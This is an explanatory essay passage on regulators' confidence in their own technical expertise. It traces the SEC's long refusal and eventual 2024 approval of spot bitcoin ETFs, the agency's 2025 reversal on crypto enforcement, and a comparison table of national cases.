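An exchange-traded fund that holds bitcoin lets people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. Canada allowed the first such fund in February 2021. The SEC refused more than 20 applications for similar products between 2018 and March 2023, mainly because it thought the stock exchanges that wanted to list them could not adequately detect fraud and manipulation in the bitcoin market.

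Canada's example gave the SEC most of what a peer jurisdiction can provide, but it did not change the SEC's mind in more than two years. One reason is that the SEC was concerned about manipulation of bitcoin's price, which can happen even while a fund in Toronto runs smoothly. The SEC may also have been too confident in its own staff to be persuaded, like the leaders in the earlier worked example who trusted their staff's advice against a rule.

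Staff at Ontario's securities regulator also refused an earlier bitcoin fund, over concerns that included market manipulation, but a panel of the regulator reversed that decision in October 2019. In both countries, reviewers overruled the people who had studied the product most closely.

In August 2023 a US federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained why it allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts whose price closely follows bitcoin's, but not funds that held bitcoin itself. On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved 11 funds holding bitcoin by three votes to two. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, who had taught a course on the technology at MIT, cast a deciding vote in favour while stressing that the SEC was not endorsing bitcoin. His understanding of the technology had not changed, but the ruling had made refusal harder, because the SEC would have needed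 a new reason that could survive another lawsuit.

### The American reversal of 2025

Gensler's SEC had brought many cases against crypto companies, arguing that they were selling unregistered investments. In June 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, and in March 2024 a judge let most of the case go ahead. During the 2024 election campaign, Donald Trump promised to fire Gensler.

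Gensler left on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. The next day the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force to develop a new approach to crypto. On 27 February the SEC dropped the Coinbase case, saying that this would help it reform its approach and did not reflect any view of the merits. In May it dropped its case against Binance, the world's largest exchange.

The agency's expertise can't have improved much in the 38 days between Gensler's departure and the end of the Coinbase case. It may have fallen, since in February the SEC replaced its 50-person crypto and cyber enforcement unit with one of about 30 that had a broader remit. The law had not changed, and the SEC had mostly been winning in that court, but the commission had new leadership. Uyeda and Hester Peirce, who ran the task force, had both been commissioners under Gensler and had long disagreed with his approach.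 They may sincerely have thought that he misread the law, so the reversal could be political without anyone acting in bad faith. But their disagreement with him was about whether a crypto token legally counts as an investment, not whether the SEC's staff understood the technology.

A foreign regulator that doubted its own expertise and copied the American approach to crypto in 2023 would have found two years later that the SEC had abandoned it. The regulator would have been wrong to treat that change as evidence about crypto.

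### Where self-doubt fits

| Case | Role of confidence in technical expertise | What else explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's delegation in 2018 | Probably some, since an official said that experts would write better rules | A habit of using industry bodies, and two thefts |
| Slow registration in Britain | A real shortage of expertise, which the FCA recognised late | More applications than expected |
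| Slow action on crypto ATMs | No evidence of any | The time it takes to investigate |
| Malta's licence | Possibly too much confidence | A government that wanted crypto business |
| American bitcoin funds | Possibly enough confidence to ignore Canada | A legal test, then a court |
| American reversal in 2025 | Almost certainly none | New leaders |

Japan is the only case here in which officials' stated doubts about their expertise match what their agency did. Its exchanges already had to register, so those doubts affected who wrote the rules rather than whether Japan had any. The British case shows that a lack of expertise can slow an agency down, but the FCA could not have avoided the task by saying it lacked expertise, because the law required it to register the companies.

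These cases can't show how often self-doubt stops an agency from acting at all, because every agency in them did something about crypto. A regulator that privately decided in 2014 that it lacked the expertise to deal with bitcoin would have left no tweets for Fahy and colleagues to count.

The FCA may soon provide a better test. In 2023 the NAO found that the FCA was recruiting AI specialists and had set up an AI strategy team, although it did not regulate AI as such. With crypto, the FCA got the duty first and then looked for enough skilled staff. If Parliament gives it specific powers over AI, the time it takes to use them could be compared with the two years it needed to clear the crypto applications, which would give some idea of how much early hiring helps.
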